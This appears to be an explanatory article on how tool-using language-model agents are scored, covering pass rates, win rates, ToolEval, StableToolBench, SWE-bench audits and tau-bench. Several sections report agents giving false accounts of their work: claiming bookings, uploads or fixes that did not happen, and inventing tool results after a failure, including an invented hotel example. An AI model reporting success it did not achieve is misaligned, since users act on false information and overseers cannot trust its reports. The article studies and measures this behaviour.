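# Pass rates and human preference in the evaluation of tool-using language model agents

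## What a tool-using agent does and what can be scored

A tool-using agent is a language model that calls external tools in a loop, reading each result before taking the next step. The tools may be search engines, code shells, web browsers or company databases, and the tasks range from repairing software to changing a customer's flight. The two main scores for such agents are the pass rate and the win rate. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which a run counts as successful under a stated rule. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the agent's run to another agent's, with a stated rule for ties. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other.

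### From a tool call to a finished run

A language model on its own only produces text, so it can describe sending an email but cannot send one. To act, it needs tool calls, which are structured outputs that name a tool and fill in its arguments. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a developer tells the model that a tool named get_weather exists and takes a location. When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model emits a call to get_weather with "Paris" as the location. Ordinary software looks up the weather and returns a result, say 25 degrees, which the model uses to write its answer to the user. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits requests, which other code carries out.

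For a longer task the same exchange repeats. The software sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with one or more calls, and the software runs them and adds the results to the conversation. The model then reads the conversation and either makes more calls or writes a final answer. The loop normally ends with a final answer, but it also ends if the model refuses or the output reaches a length limit. So an evaluator can learn very little about whether the agent finished the job from the fact that the run ended.

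The harness is the software around the model that offers the tools, passes back results and sets limits on steps or cost. Any score measures the model and the harness together, and the harness can matter a great deal. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran ChatGPT in two ways on the same test instructions. It passed 40.2% of them on average when it had to follow a single line of action to the end, and 64.8% when the harness let it branch, abandoning one line to try another. Extra tool calls explain part of the gain, but probably not most of it. In a preliminary comparison at the same total cost, repeated single-line runs passed 44.5%, against 63.8% for the branching search.

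A finished run produces a final answer, which is the message the user reads, and a trajectory, which is the full record of the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. It often also changes the environment, for example by adding a row to a database or editing a file. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a flight-booking agent to illustrate the difference between the final answer and the state of the environment. The agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

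### Why a single text answer is easier to score

An evaluator can score a quiz answer by comparing it with a key. Agents' runs rarely have such a key, because many sequences of calls can reach the same goal. For this reason, Qin and colleagues judged it infeasible to write down one correct path per instruction. Anthropic tried checking for particular tool calls in a particular order and found such tests too brittle, since agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers had not considered. The end result can also be unexpected. On a flight-booking task in tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and got the user a better solution than the one the designers expected, but the test marked it as a failure.

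Several benchmarks therefore score the outcome of a run rather than its path. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes the usual rule, under which a run passes if it leaves the simulated world in a state equivalent to the one a reference sequence of calls would produce. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) notes that such benchmarks also check the final response to the user. This approach allows for different paths to the same outcome, but *A Matter of TASTE* acknowledges that a single yes-or-no check on the end state does not measure how efficiently the agent worked or how well it dealt with the user.

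Tools also break and change. Qin and colleagues started with 10,853 tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for software services, and kept 3,451 after removing those that failed, responded slowly or returned junk. The remaining tools kept changing, so a comparison between two agents is fair only if both use the same versions. *Experience Rot* (2026) shows how a change can affect an agent that has learned the old way of using a tool. In 184 of 350 runs, the agent made its first change to the environment in the old way and never read the result back; 183 of those runs failed. In another 97 runs, the agent made the same mistake but read the result back, and 94 of those runs succeeded.

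Across a larger set of runs in the same work, 347 of 348 failures ended with a reply that reported the task as done. The count includes any reply that contains a word like "scheduled" or "updated" and no word of failure. This rule is crude, but it is unlikely to be wrong about nearly all of them.

*HINTBench* (2026) calls this fault a "state false report". For example, an agent tells the user that an order has gone through when it is still a draft, or reports that all five files uploaded when only three did. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how common the fault is in 9,876 tau2-bench runs. In the airline and retail tasks, between 45% and 48% of failed runs ended with a claim of success that the database contradicted, compared with 3% in telecom tasks. The simulated user in telecom tasks could check the state independently, which may explain the lower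 rate, but one such domain isn't enough to confirm this. The models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are no longer the newest, so the percentages may be out of date.

The problem also occurs outside simulations. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) annotated 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database's missing tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. An agent can also do good work and describe it inaccurately, or fail and report the failure accurately, so a single score for the run will conflate the quality of the work with the accuracy of the report.

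When an agent's writing and its actions differ in quality, the actions seem to be worse. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) classified the failures of agents that had to update real calendars, notes, reminders and email, and found missing, incomplete or misdirected updates in 95.4% of failed runs. The agents had often produced plausible intermediate output, so an evaluator who read only that output would have had little reason to fail them.

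### Three kinds of judge

An automatic check is a program that scores an agent's run without human judgement, for instance by running a unit test or comparing database states. It is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can apply its criteria too literally. Anthropic reports that a grader for the benchmark CORE-Bench penalised the answer "96.12" for not matching "96.124991…". Fixing such faults and using a less restrictive harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42% to 95%.

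A model judge is a language model prompted to grade a run or choose between two runs. It can handle free-form text and open-ended tasks, but it may give different verdicts on the same work, and evaluators have to check its verdicts against human ones before relying on them. Human judges are slow and expensive, and some work needs an expert judge.

The quality of a verdict depends heavily on what the judge looks at and how carefully. Advani gave whole trajectories to five model judges under five different prompts and asked whether the agent had completed the task. No judge scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from true ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to answer "completed", whether or not the agent had done anything.

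Those judges included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, and newer models can do better. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that compares the claims in a report, one at a time, with the trajectory. It reached 93.06% on a measure that balances accuracy on faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was given the same records but only a plain request to find unfaithful claims. The two studies used different data and asked different questions, so the gap between their results doesn't measure progress. But the 13-point difference suggests that a model judge that already has the evidence still benefits from being told how to use it.

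### An invented example: the hotel and the news

In an invented example, a user asks two agents to book a room for Friday near 14 Mill Lane and to find three news items about the town.

Agent A books a room and finds three news items. Its summary is awkward, with the hotel's name in the middle of the news and the price given twice. Agent B also finds three news items, but its hotel tool returns an error and no reservation is made. B still writes a polished message that names a hotel, says the room is booked, and gives the news in three crisp sentences.

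| Judge | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Program that searches the final message for a hotel, a confirmation and three news items | Pass | Pass |
| Program that looks for the reservation in the booking database | Pass | Fail |
| Human who reads only the final messages | Probably loses | Probably wins |
| Human who also sees the trajectories or the database | Wins | Loses |

If a hundred tasks went the same way, B would have a pass rate of 100% by the text check, a pass rate of 0% by the database check, and a win rate close to 100% among people who saw only the messages. All three numbers would be accurate, but a reader who saw just one of them, without its scoring rule, could easily pick the wrong agent.

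The database check scores the booking correctly but ignores the rest of the response. A would still pass if it had left out the news items, because they aren't recorded in the booking database. Its clumsy prose doesn't affect the score either, though a human reader would notice it at once. B would still have failed if it had admitted that the booking had not gone through and delivered only the news. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) criticizes tool-use benchmarks in general for giving an invented answer and a truthful report of failure the same score, because neither contains what the user asked for. The difference matters to the user, who can book somewhere else if told of the failure but otherwise arrives on Friday without a booking.

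The likelihood of B's behaviour depends a lot on how the tool fails. Software can mark a result as an error, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows a good reply in that case, an apology explaining that the service is unavailable. Sethi and colleagues forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call tools that always returned something unusable. When the result carried an error status, the model never misreported it under a prompt typical of deployed agents. But when the status was "ok" and the value itself was blanked out, 45.3% of responses were dishonest, most often because the model made up a value or passed the useless one on as real. The test involved looking up values rather than taking actions such as booking, so the figures may not carry over exactly. Still, Agent B is most believable if its hotel tool returns "ok" but no reservation.

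*Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (Luo, Gema and colleagues, 2025) defines "pass rate" differently, as the share of tool calls that return no error, whether or not the result is useful. In one example, a model searched Wikipedia for Nicole Kidman's name to find out where she was born and got an article about one of her films. That call counts as a pass, though the model ended up with no answer. Under this rule, Agent B's news searches would pass and only its hotel call would fail.

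### Where the pairing comes from

Agent evaluation borrowed the win rate from chat model evaluation. *AlpacaEval*, a widely used leaderboard, defined it as the fraction of cases in which a judge prefers a model's output to that of a fixed reference model. Its first version used GPT-4 as the judge and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the reference. In 2023 Qin and colleagues adapted the win rate for tool use and combined it with a pass rate in an evaluator named ToolEval. ChatGPT was the judge, with written rules for what passes and a list of criteria for which run is better. They treated the pass rate as a basic requirement and added the win rate because the pass rate doesn't measure how well an agent completes a task. In their results, text-davinci-003 with the branching search passed more instructions than the reference agent, 43.1% against 40.2%, but its win rate against that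 agent was only 46.3%, with ties split evenly.

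## Pass rate when a language model is the judge

To calculate its pass rate, ToolEval used ChatGPT to judge whether the agent had done the task in each run and whether the tools made the task possible at all. If ChatGPT judged a task impossible, the agent could pass without doing it. The pass rate therefore depends partly on which tasks ChatGPT judges possible, and a 2024 audit found that these judgments could affect the rate more than the judgments of whether the agent had done the task.

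### ToolEval's rules, branch by branch

ToolEval scores agents on ToolBench, a set of tasks that Qin and colleagues built around tools from RapidAPI. Each tool offers one or more APIs, the individual functions that an agent can call. The agent ends a run by calling a special function, either "Finish with Final Answer", which carries the message to the user, or "Finish by Giving Up".

The judge first classifies the task as solvable or unsolvable. A task is solvable if, for example, at least one of the tools could help with it. It is unsolvable if every API is irrelevant or the user has supplied something invalid, such as a bad email address. The judge then labels the run Pass, Fail or Unsure.

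| Task | Ending | What happened | Label | Did the user get what they asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Gave up | Tried all the APIs extensively and got nothing helpful | Pass | No |
| Solvable | Gave up | Tried only a few APIs, or got valid information | Fail | No |
| Solvable | Final answer | Tried all the APIs and got nothing valid; the answer is a refusal or doesn't resolve the task | Pass | No |
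| Solvable | Final answer | Got valid information, but the answer is a refusal or incomplete | Fail | Not fully |
| Solvable | Final answer | The answer completely resolves the task | Pass | Yes |
| Solvable | Final answer | The judge can't tell from the answer | Unsure | Unknown |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | The answer resolves the task after all | Pass | Yes |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | The answer is a refusal | Pass | No |
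| Unsolvable | Final answer | The agent invented a success | Fail | No |
| Unsolvable | Gave up | Anything | Pass | No |

Six of the ten branches lead to a pass, and in four of those the user gets nothing.

There is a reasonable case for counting a justified refusal as a pass. RapidAPI's tools broke often, and a rule that failed the agent for every dead tool would partly measure the marketplace's reliability. The rules also give credit for honestly reporting failure, which Sethi and colleagues found missing from tool-use benchmarks in general. But most readers would take a pass rate to mean the share of tasks completed, and this one also counts justified refusals. Qin and colleagues' own model, ToolLLaMA, passed 66.7% of instructions with the branching search, including any that ended in such a refusal.

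The rules also treat invented answers inconsistently, forbidding them only if the task is unsolvable. Suppose a task is solvable in principle but every tool is down, and the agent tries them all and then makes up an answer. That answer doesn't resolve the task, so the run passes if the third row is read literally. A judge might still fail the run, but the written rules don't require it.

An agent that completes part of a task can fail where one that completes none of it would pass. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, describe a user organising a film festival who wants award-winning films from Vimeo, people to invite as judges, and a streaming link for a YouTube video. The Vimeo functions were all down. One agent tried two of them, moved on to YouTube, and delivered the link. Read literally, the rules make this run a fail, because a tool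 returned valid information and the answer is incomplete. If YouTube had been down too, an agent that tried everything and apologised would have passed.

ChatGPT judges each run at least four times, and the majority verdict is used. Voting reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Qin and colleagues found that the verdicts matched human ones in 87.1% of cases. This figure measures the written rules and the judge together.

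### The rules as the software applied them

Other teams that ran ToolEval describe scoring rules that differ from the published table. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that ToolEval counted an unsolvable task as a pass whatever the answer was. It chose pass or fail at random when the judge could not determine whether an answer solved a solvable task. It also chose at random when the judge could not determine whether the task was solvable, unless the answer was clearly a success.

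In Chen and colleagues' account, a run that doesn't end with a final answer fails immediately. Otherwise, the judge passes the run if the answer resolves the task. If the answer doesn't resolve it, the judge checks whether the task was solvable and passes the run if it wasn't.

Under the published rules, an agent facing an unsolvable task passes if it gives up and fails if it invents an answer. Chen and colleagues' account reverses both results, and the third account also passes an agent that invents an answer. So the one rule that explicitly penalised invented answers seems not to have been applied in practice.

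ToolBench's first release used an even simpler rule, without a judge. A run passed if it ended with a final answer within the step limit. Chen and colleagues used this rule for their main results, with a limit of 200 actions, and threw out answers containing words like "sorry" or "apologize". Their model, TP-LLaMA, passed 65% of tasks, and ToolLLaMA passed 49%. When they ran the agents again and applied the version with a judge, TP-LLaMA passed 36% and ToolLLaMA 32%, which reduced the gap from 16 points to 4.

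Chen and colleagues suggest that TP-LLaMA is more likely to give a partial answer, which the first rule rewards. But access limits on their RapidAPI accounts in the second round also affected the comparison. Some APIs allowed only five calls a month, which hurt performance on the complex tasks that TP-LLaMA was best at.

### An audit of ToolBench

In early 2024, Guo and colleagues tried to reproduce ToolBench's published scores on one group of 200 tasks, using the same model versions and settings. ToolLLaMA's pass rate with tree search, the branching search described in the previous section, fell from 57.0% to 34.0%. With chain-of-thought, where the agent follows a single line of action, it fell from 25.0% to 15.0%. ChatGPT's pass rate with tree search barely changed, from 54.5% to 53.2%. These unequal drops changed the gaps between agents, whereas an equal drop would have been tolerable.

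Scores may depend on whether the tools still work. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write a call to each of ToolBench's 16,464 APIs, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. About a quarter of all the APIs failed because of fixable errors in ToolBench's local copy of their documentation, and another 6.4% refused authorisation, so the failure rate overstates how many services had disappeared. To test whether such failures affect scores, Guo and colleagues disabled 10%, 20% and then 50% of a set of working tools, and performance fell considerably.

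The judge, a version of GPT-3.5, was the other suspected cause. Guo and colleagues ran ChatGPT three times with each method on the same 200 tasks and counted the judge's verdicts.

| Run | Tasks called unsolvable | Answers called solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, first | 23 | 19 | 33.0% |
| Chain-of-thought, second | 29 | 16 | 31.5% |
| Chain-of-thought, third | 40 | 20 | 37.5% |
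| Tree search, first | 68 | 17 | 50.5% |
| Tree search, second | 59 | 20 | 46.5% |
| Tree search, third | 54 | 22 | 55.0% |

In the first run of each method, tree search solved two fewer tasks than chain-of-thought, but its pass rate was 17.5 points higher, a difference of 35 passes. The judge called 45 more tasks unsolvable under tree search, and each of those was an automatic pass. Averaged over three runs, tree search had about 33 more passes than chain-of-thought, with about 30 more unsolvable verdicts and just over one more solved answer.

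The tasks were identical in all six runs, so the number judged unsolvable should have been the same. The order of the checks may partly explain why it wasn't. In Chen and colleagues' account, a run without a final answer fails before the judge considers solvability. If so, and if the software records that run's task as solvable by default, a method that reaches a final answer more often will also have more tasks judged unsolvable. But the count also went from 23 to 40 between runs of the same method, which suggests that the judge was inconsistent too.

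These counts don't fully explain the pass rates. In the first chain-of-thought run, the judge was unsure about 9 tasks and 11 answers. Counting all of those as passes, along with every unsolvable task and solved answer, gives only 62, but a pass rate of 33.0% means 66 out of 200. Something must be missing from the published counts, perhaps the vote over several verdicts. Still, it's hard to see how a correction of that size could turn 17 solved answers into a real success rate of 50.5%.

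### Repairing the tools and the task list

StableToolBench, which came out of the audit, replaces the live tools with a virtual server. For each call an agent makes, the server first looks for a stored response to exactly that call. If it finds none, it tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo makes up a response from the API's documentation and up to five real examples. The server stores the new response, so the next agent to make the same call gets the same result. Guo and colleagues' final store of 164,980 responses had a match for about 97% of calls by the original ToolBench agents and for between 76% and 91% of calls by newer agents.

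Simulating the API responses made the scores much steadier. With half of the chosen tools disabled, GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought scored 49.0%, against 49.1% with all of them working. But an agent may now pass by giving the user made-up information. Guo and colleagues accept this, saying that if a user asks about today's weather, the simulator only has to produce a reasonable temperature, not the real one. Three human annotators who compared real and simulated responses from 70 APIs couldn't reliably tell which was real.

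The simulator also rarely returns errors, because its prompt requires it to leave the error field empty and give a response with practical content, even if the real examples are mostly error messages. The store keeps some real errors, but a simulated hotel service will nearly always have a room. An agent that misreports failed bookings, like Agent B in the invented example, would have few chances to do so.

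The second repair was a fixed list of solvable tasks. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 whether each of ToolBench's 1,100 tasks was solvable, and kept 765. The paper's threshold is "more than two" models, which would mean all three, but Guo, Cheng and colleagues call it a majority vote on the project's web page. Their test of solvability was stricter than ToolEval's because the tools had to be enough to complete the task, whereas ToolEval required only one tool that might help. It also excluded requests with missing details, such as a request for directions to an unnamed restaurant.

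The list surely contains mistakes. When three people labelled 100 of these solvability questions, GPT-4 Turbo was right on 80%, Gemini Pro on 82% and Claude 2 on 71%. But the same mistakes now apply to every agent, whereas under ToolEval the judge could label a task impossible for one agent and possible for another.

### The solvable pass rate

On the 765 remaining tasks, the judge only has to decide whether the answer is solved, unsolved or unsure. The solvable pass rate is the average score on these tasks. A solved answer earns 1 point, and almost certainly an unsure answer earns 0.5 and an unsolved answer 0. Guo and colleagues give the last two values the other way round, writing that "Solved, Unsolved, or Unsure" earn 1, 0.5 and 0 points respectively, and they repeat this on the web page. Under that rule, an agent that definitely failed every task would score 50%. ToolLLaMA with chain-of-thought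 scored 25.2% on one group of tasks, which would be possible only if the judge had been unsure about at least about half of its answers. In the audit, the judge was unsure about roughly one answer in ten or fewer.

Guo and colleagues also replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but the evidence for this change is uneven. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human labels on whether an answer solves the task 74% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 68% of the time, a difference of three answers in a sample of 50 questions. The pass rate now depends only on this question. GPT-4 Turbo was much better than GPT-3.5 at comparing two runs, where the figures were 78% and 56%.

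After the repair, GPT-3.5 still had a higher solvable pass rate with tree search (63.0%) than with chain-of-thought (46.6%). The advantage of tree search therefore seems to be real, at least when the tools nearly always respond, even though the audit showed that the old pass rate measured it poorly.

### One benchmark, two rankings

StableToolBench also reports a solvable win rate, which compares each agent's runs with those of GPT-3.5 (version 0613) using chain-of-thought. If only one of the two runs solved the task, that run wins. Otherwise GPT-4 Turbo chooses between them. Guo and colleagues published pass rates from February and May 2024, and win rates from May. All of these models are long obsolete, so only the changes in their scores still matter.

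| Agent | Pass rate, February | Pass rate, May | Win rate, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (0613), tree search | 68.1 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (1106), tree search | 69.9 | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, tree search | 73.2 | 60.6 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4 (0613), tree search | 69.7 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, chain-of-thought | 60.8 | 53.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (1106), chain-of-thought | 52.1 | 48.8 | 51.2 |
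| GPT-4 (0613), chain-of-thought | 55.4 | 48.2 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (0613), chain-of-thought | 49.1 | 46.6 | Reference |

In May, the agent with the highest pass rate in this table was GPT-3.5 (0613) with tree search, which tied for third by win rate. GPT-4 Turbo with chain-of-thought had the highest win rate but was fifth by pass rate.

If the agents' successes were independent of each other, the rule that a solved run beats an unsolved one would settle roughly half of the pairs, leaving the judge to choose between runs in the rest. GPT-4 Turbo with chain-of-thought would then need to win about 86% of those remaining pairs to reach 71.3%, while GPT-3.5 with tree search would need about 63% to reach its own score. Successes aren't independent, though, because the agents tend to fail on the same hard tasks. In the most extreme case, where the reference agent never solved a task that its opponent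 missed, the two figures would be about 69% and 58%. Under either assumption, the judge chose GPT-4 Turbo's runs more often than its pass rate would suggest.

The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. But the same judge also decided the pass rates, and there GPT-4 Turbo did worse than GPT-3.5 when both used tree search. Bias could explain this pattern only if it mainly affected comparisons between answers. GPT-4 Turbo may also have written better answers, including to tasks it didn't fully solve. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a second judge from another company would have helped.

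### When the judge's version changes

Between February and May, every pass rate in the table fell, by 2.5 to 12.6 points. GPT-4 Turbo with tree search fell the most and lost first place to GPT-3.5 (0613) with tree search, which had been fourth. One known difference is the judge, which was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo in February and the April 9, 2024 version in May. Guo and colleagues may also have run the agents again in between, so the new judge may not explain the whole change. The simulator seems unlikely to be the cause, since changing its version or its randomness setting moved the February scores by about four points at most.

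The published margins of error, mostly around one point, come from running each agent once and judging that run three times. They measure how consistently one judge scores the same set of runs. They don't include the variation between an agent's own runs or the effect of using a different judge.

Chen and colleagues tested the judge's effect more directly by having two versions of GPT-3.5 apply the rule with a solvability check. ToolLLaMA passed 32% of tasks according to one version and 51% according to the other. On the hardest group, where tasks need several tools from different categories, the figures were 25% and 68%. After having each judge repeat its verdicts seven times, Chen and colleagues traced most of the difference to how the two versions decided whether a task was solvable, which Guo and colleagues had also found to be a weak point.

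Chen and colleagues conclude that relative scores may be more meaningful than absolute ones. Their results partly support this. The three models they compared finished in the same overall order under both judges, but TP-LLaMA led ToolLLaMA by only 4 points with one judge and 2 with the other, and the two models swapped places on two of the six groups of tasks. The leader on StableToolBench also changed between February and May, which is another reason for caution. A large gap between two agents will probably remain under a new judge, but a gap of a few points may not.

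### Other rules under the same name

Later work kept the term "pass rate", often citing Qin and colleagues for it, but changed the rule for deciding a pass. In *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o the user's request, the tools' responses and the final answer, and ask it for "Pass" or "Fail". They collect five verdicts and take the majority. Their rule has no "unsure" label and no automatic pass for an impossible task.

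The difference is clear when tools are missing. Treviño and colleagues removed tools that the tasks needed, and GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 68% to 28%. It fell to 11% when an ordinary person couldn't easily stand in for the missing tool. ToolEval's published rules would count many of these tasks as unsolvable, and an agent could pass all of those by refusing. A refusal should fail under Treviño and colleagues' rule because it doesn't complete the request.

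This stricter rule ignores whether an agent notices that tools are missing. Before each attempt, Treviño and colleagues asked the agent whether it had the right tools. With tools missing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet expressed doubt or said no in 70% of cases and GPT-4o in only 6%, yet Claude's pass rate was slightly lower, at 25%. A user might well prefer the agent that notices the problem. Treviño and colleagues report awareness as a separate score, which seems better than mixing it into the pass rate, as ToolEval does, because a reader can see how good an agent is at each.

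A judge can also pass an answer that rests on a guess about what the user meant. In another test, Treviño and colleagues removed essential details from requests, and GPT-4o still passed 36% of them. In one example, the user asks how "the stock" is doing today without naming a company, and the model treats this as a question about the S&P 500 index. The judge may accept that reading, though the answer could be useless to someone who owns shares in one particular firm. When people checked this judge on 95 answers, they agreed with it 83.2% of the time, but all of those answers came from tasks with complete requests and working tools, where these difficulties are least likely to arise.

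Luo and colleagues' pass rate counts tool calls that return no error, so it is even further from measuring task success. In one of their tests on trivia questions, a small Llama 3 model had a pass rate of 99.7%, but only 55.5% of the tool responses contained the answer. The pass rate is reliable because no judge is involved, but it mostly shows that the model can write a valid search query.

### MirrorAPI and a judge that stays the same

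StableToolBench's repair had left the benchmark dependent on OpenAI models for both the simulator and the judge. Either could change or disappear when the company updated its models. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, replaced the simulator with MirrorAPI, a small open model trained on 95,272 pairs of requests and responses, most of them real, from more than 7,000 APIs. For some of these pairs, the training data also included another model's explanation of how the API probably worked.

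MirrorAPI's output was then compared with real responses using BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. On successful calls to APIs that it hadn't seen in training, MirrorAPI scored 35.6 and GPT-4o scored 13.4. On failed calls, the scores were 89.9 and 10.7. Error messages are probably more formulaic than other responses, which would make them easier for a trained model to reproduce. The content MirrorAPI produces for successful calls to unfamiliar APIs is still largely guesswork.

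MirrorAPI's handling of failed calls matters for the pass rate because it restores some of the difficulty that the first simulator had removed. Guo and colleagues kept about 10,000 failed calls in the training data, all caused by missing or incorrect parameters, so an agent that makes these mistakes should again get an error. But they filtered out other failures, such as temporary outages, so the simulated tools are still easier to use than real ones. They report that agents' results with MirrorAPI are comparable to those with real tools.

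Guo and colleagues switched the judge for the solvable pass rate again, to GPT-4o, so scores from 2025 aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. They also added a new measure, Final Answer Completeness. For its judge, they trained an open Llama model on 3,714 answers that three OpenAI models had labelled as solved or unsolved. It reached 88.3% accuracy against two human annotators on a sample of 77. StableToolBench offers this judge for download, so two teams can use exactly the same one years apart, which was never possible with ChatGPT.

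The new judge receives only the request and the final answer. Guo and colleagues argue that users need the answer and that how the agent reached it matters less. That is fair for a question whose answer the user can check, but it works badly for an action such as booking a hotel, because this judge would probably mark Agent B's message as solved every time.

The solvable pass rate was still in use in January 2026, when Wizwand's leaderboard *Tool Calling on StableToolBench I3-Inst* listed published results for six methods on StableToolBench's group of tasks that combine tools from different categories. The best method scored 48.3%, the second best 41%, and two more between 40% and 41%. That group had 61 tasks in the original list. If it still does, the best method leads by between four and five tasks, and the next three are less than one task apart.

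## Pass rate from tests and end states, in one run and in many

An automatic check is more consistent than ToolEval's judge, because a program nearly always returns the same verdict on the same finished run. But it also repeats its mistakes, and audits since 2024 have found many of them. Two designs are especially common. One runs a software project's tests on code that an agent has changed, and the other compares a database with the state it should be in after a conversation with a customer.

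### Running a project's tests on a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. They first selected those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of the change, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test failed without it and passed with it. This left 2,294 tasks.

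The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and produces a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The evaluation software applies the patch and runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some of these, the "fail-to-pass" tests, check whether the patch resolves the issue. The others, a median of 51 per task, check whether the patch broke anything that used to work. The agent passes the task only if every test passes.

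An agent can fix the issue in any way, which suits work with many valid solutions. But the developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. In 60% of the tasks, a single fail-to-pass test determines whether the issue is resolved, so the result depends heavily on what that test covers.

Some tests cover too little. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library that was crashing unexpectedly with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." A patch generated by the agent CodeStory passed the tests, but with it SymPy no longer raised the error properly for a point that had complex coordinates.

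Other tests check for things the task description doesn't specify. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from Pylint, a code checker, in which the tests import a function named get_annotation. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another task, the original pull request fixed three issues and the tests check all three, but the agent sees only one.

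### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI had already tried to remove such tasks. In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Veritas* that the developers flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and that OpenAI discarded 68.3%. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

For its 2026 audit, OpenAI picked 138 of those 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks: tests that enforced unstated implementation details (35.5%), tests of functions that the issue didn't mention (18.8%), and other problems (5.1%).

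That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI had picked tasks that a model kept failing, and overly strict tests would be more common among those, so the other 362 tasks probably have fewer faults of this kind. Still, 82 faulty tasks are enough to make comparisons between the best models unreliable. An agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

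Models could also pass some of the faulty tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the issue didn't specify, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which software version introduced it. OpenAI also probed models from three companies, including its own, and got each to reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. An overly strict test therefore favours a model that has seen the answer in training. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks.

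The recommendation lasted less than a year. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

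The reviewers sorted the faults into four types: overly strict tests, instructions that left out requirements, misleading instructions, and tests that checked too little. The engineers chose the last type as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. That leaves about 25% where an agent working only from the instructions would probably fail. Yet the best model failed fewer than 20% of the tasks, so it must have passed some of the unfair ones. It may have worked out the missing details from the surrounding code, or it may have seen the solutions before. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

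### Comparing the final database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. When the conversation ends, a program makes two checks:

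1. The database must be identical to the expected one, in which the return of the water bottle is the only change.
2. The agent's messages must contain the text "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts.

The run passes if both checks succeed. The agent can look things up in any order and word its replies however it likes.

Grading by the final database state works only if each task has exactly one right outcome. To work towards this, Yao and colleagues watched trial runs and rewrote the customer's instructions until they found no more ambiguities. They acknowledge that an agent may still pass despite making a mistake. For example, the policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step leaves the database in the same state as one that asks for it.

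*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecom tasks, in which the customer also has tools, such as an airplane mode switch on a simulated phone. For these tasks, the program checks a list of conditions, such as whether the phone has service, so any series of repairs that meets them will pass. Barres and colleagues generated the tasks from small building blocks, which let them confirm by program that the reference solution meets every condition and that an incomplete version doesn't.

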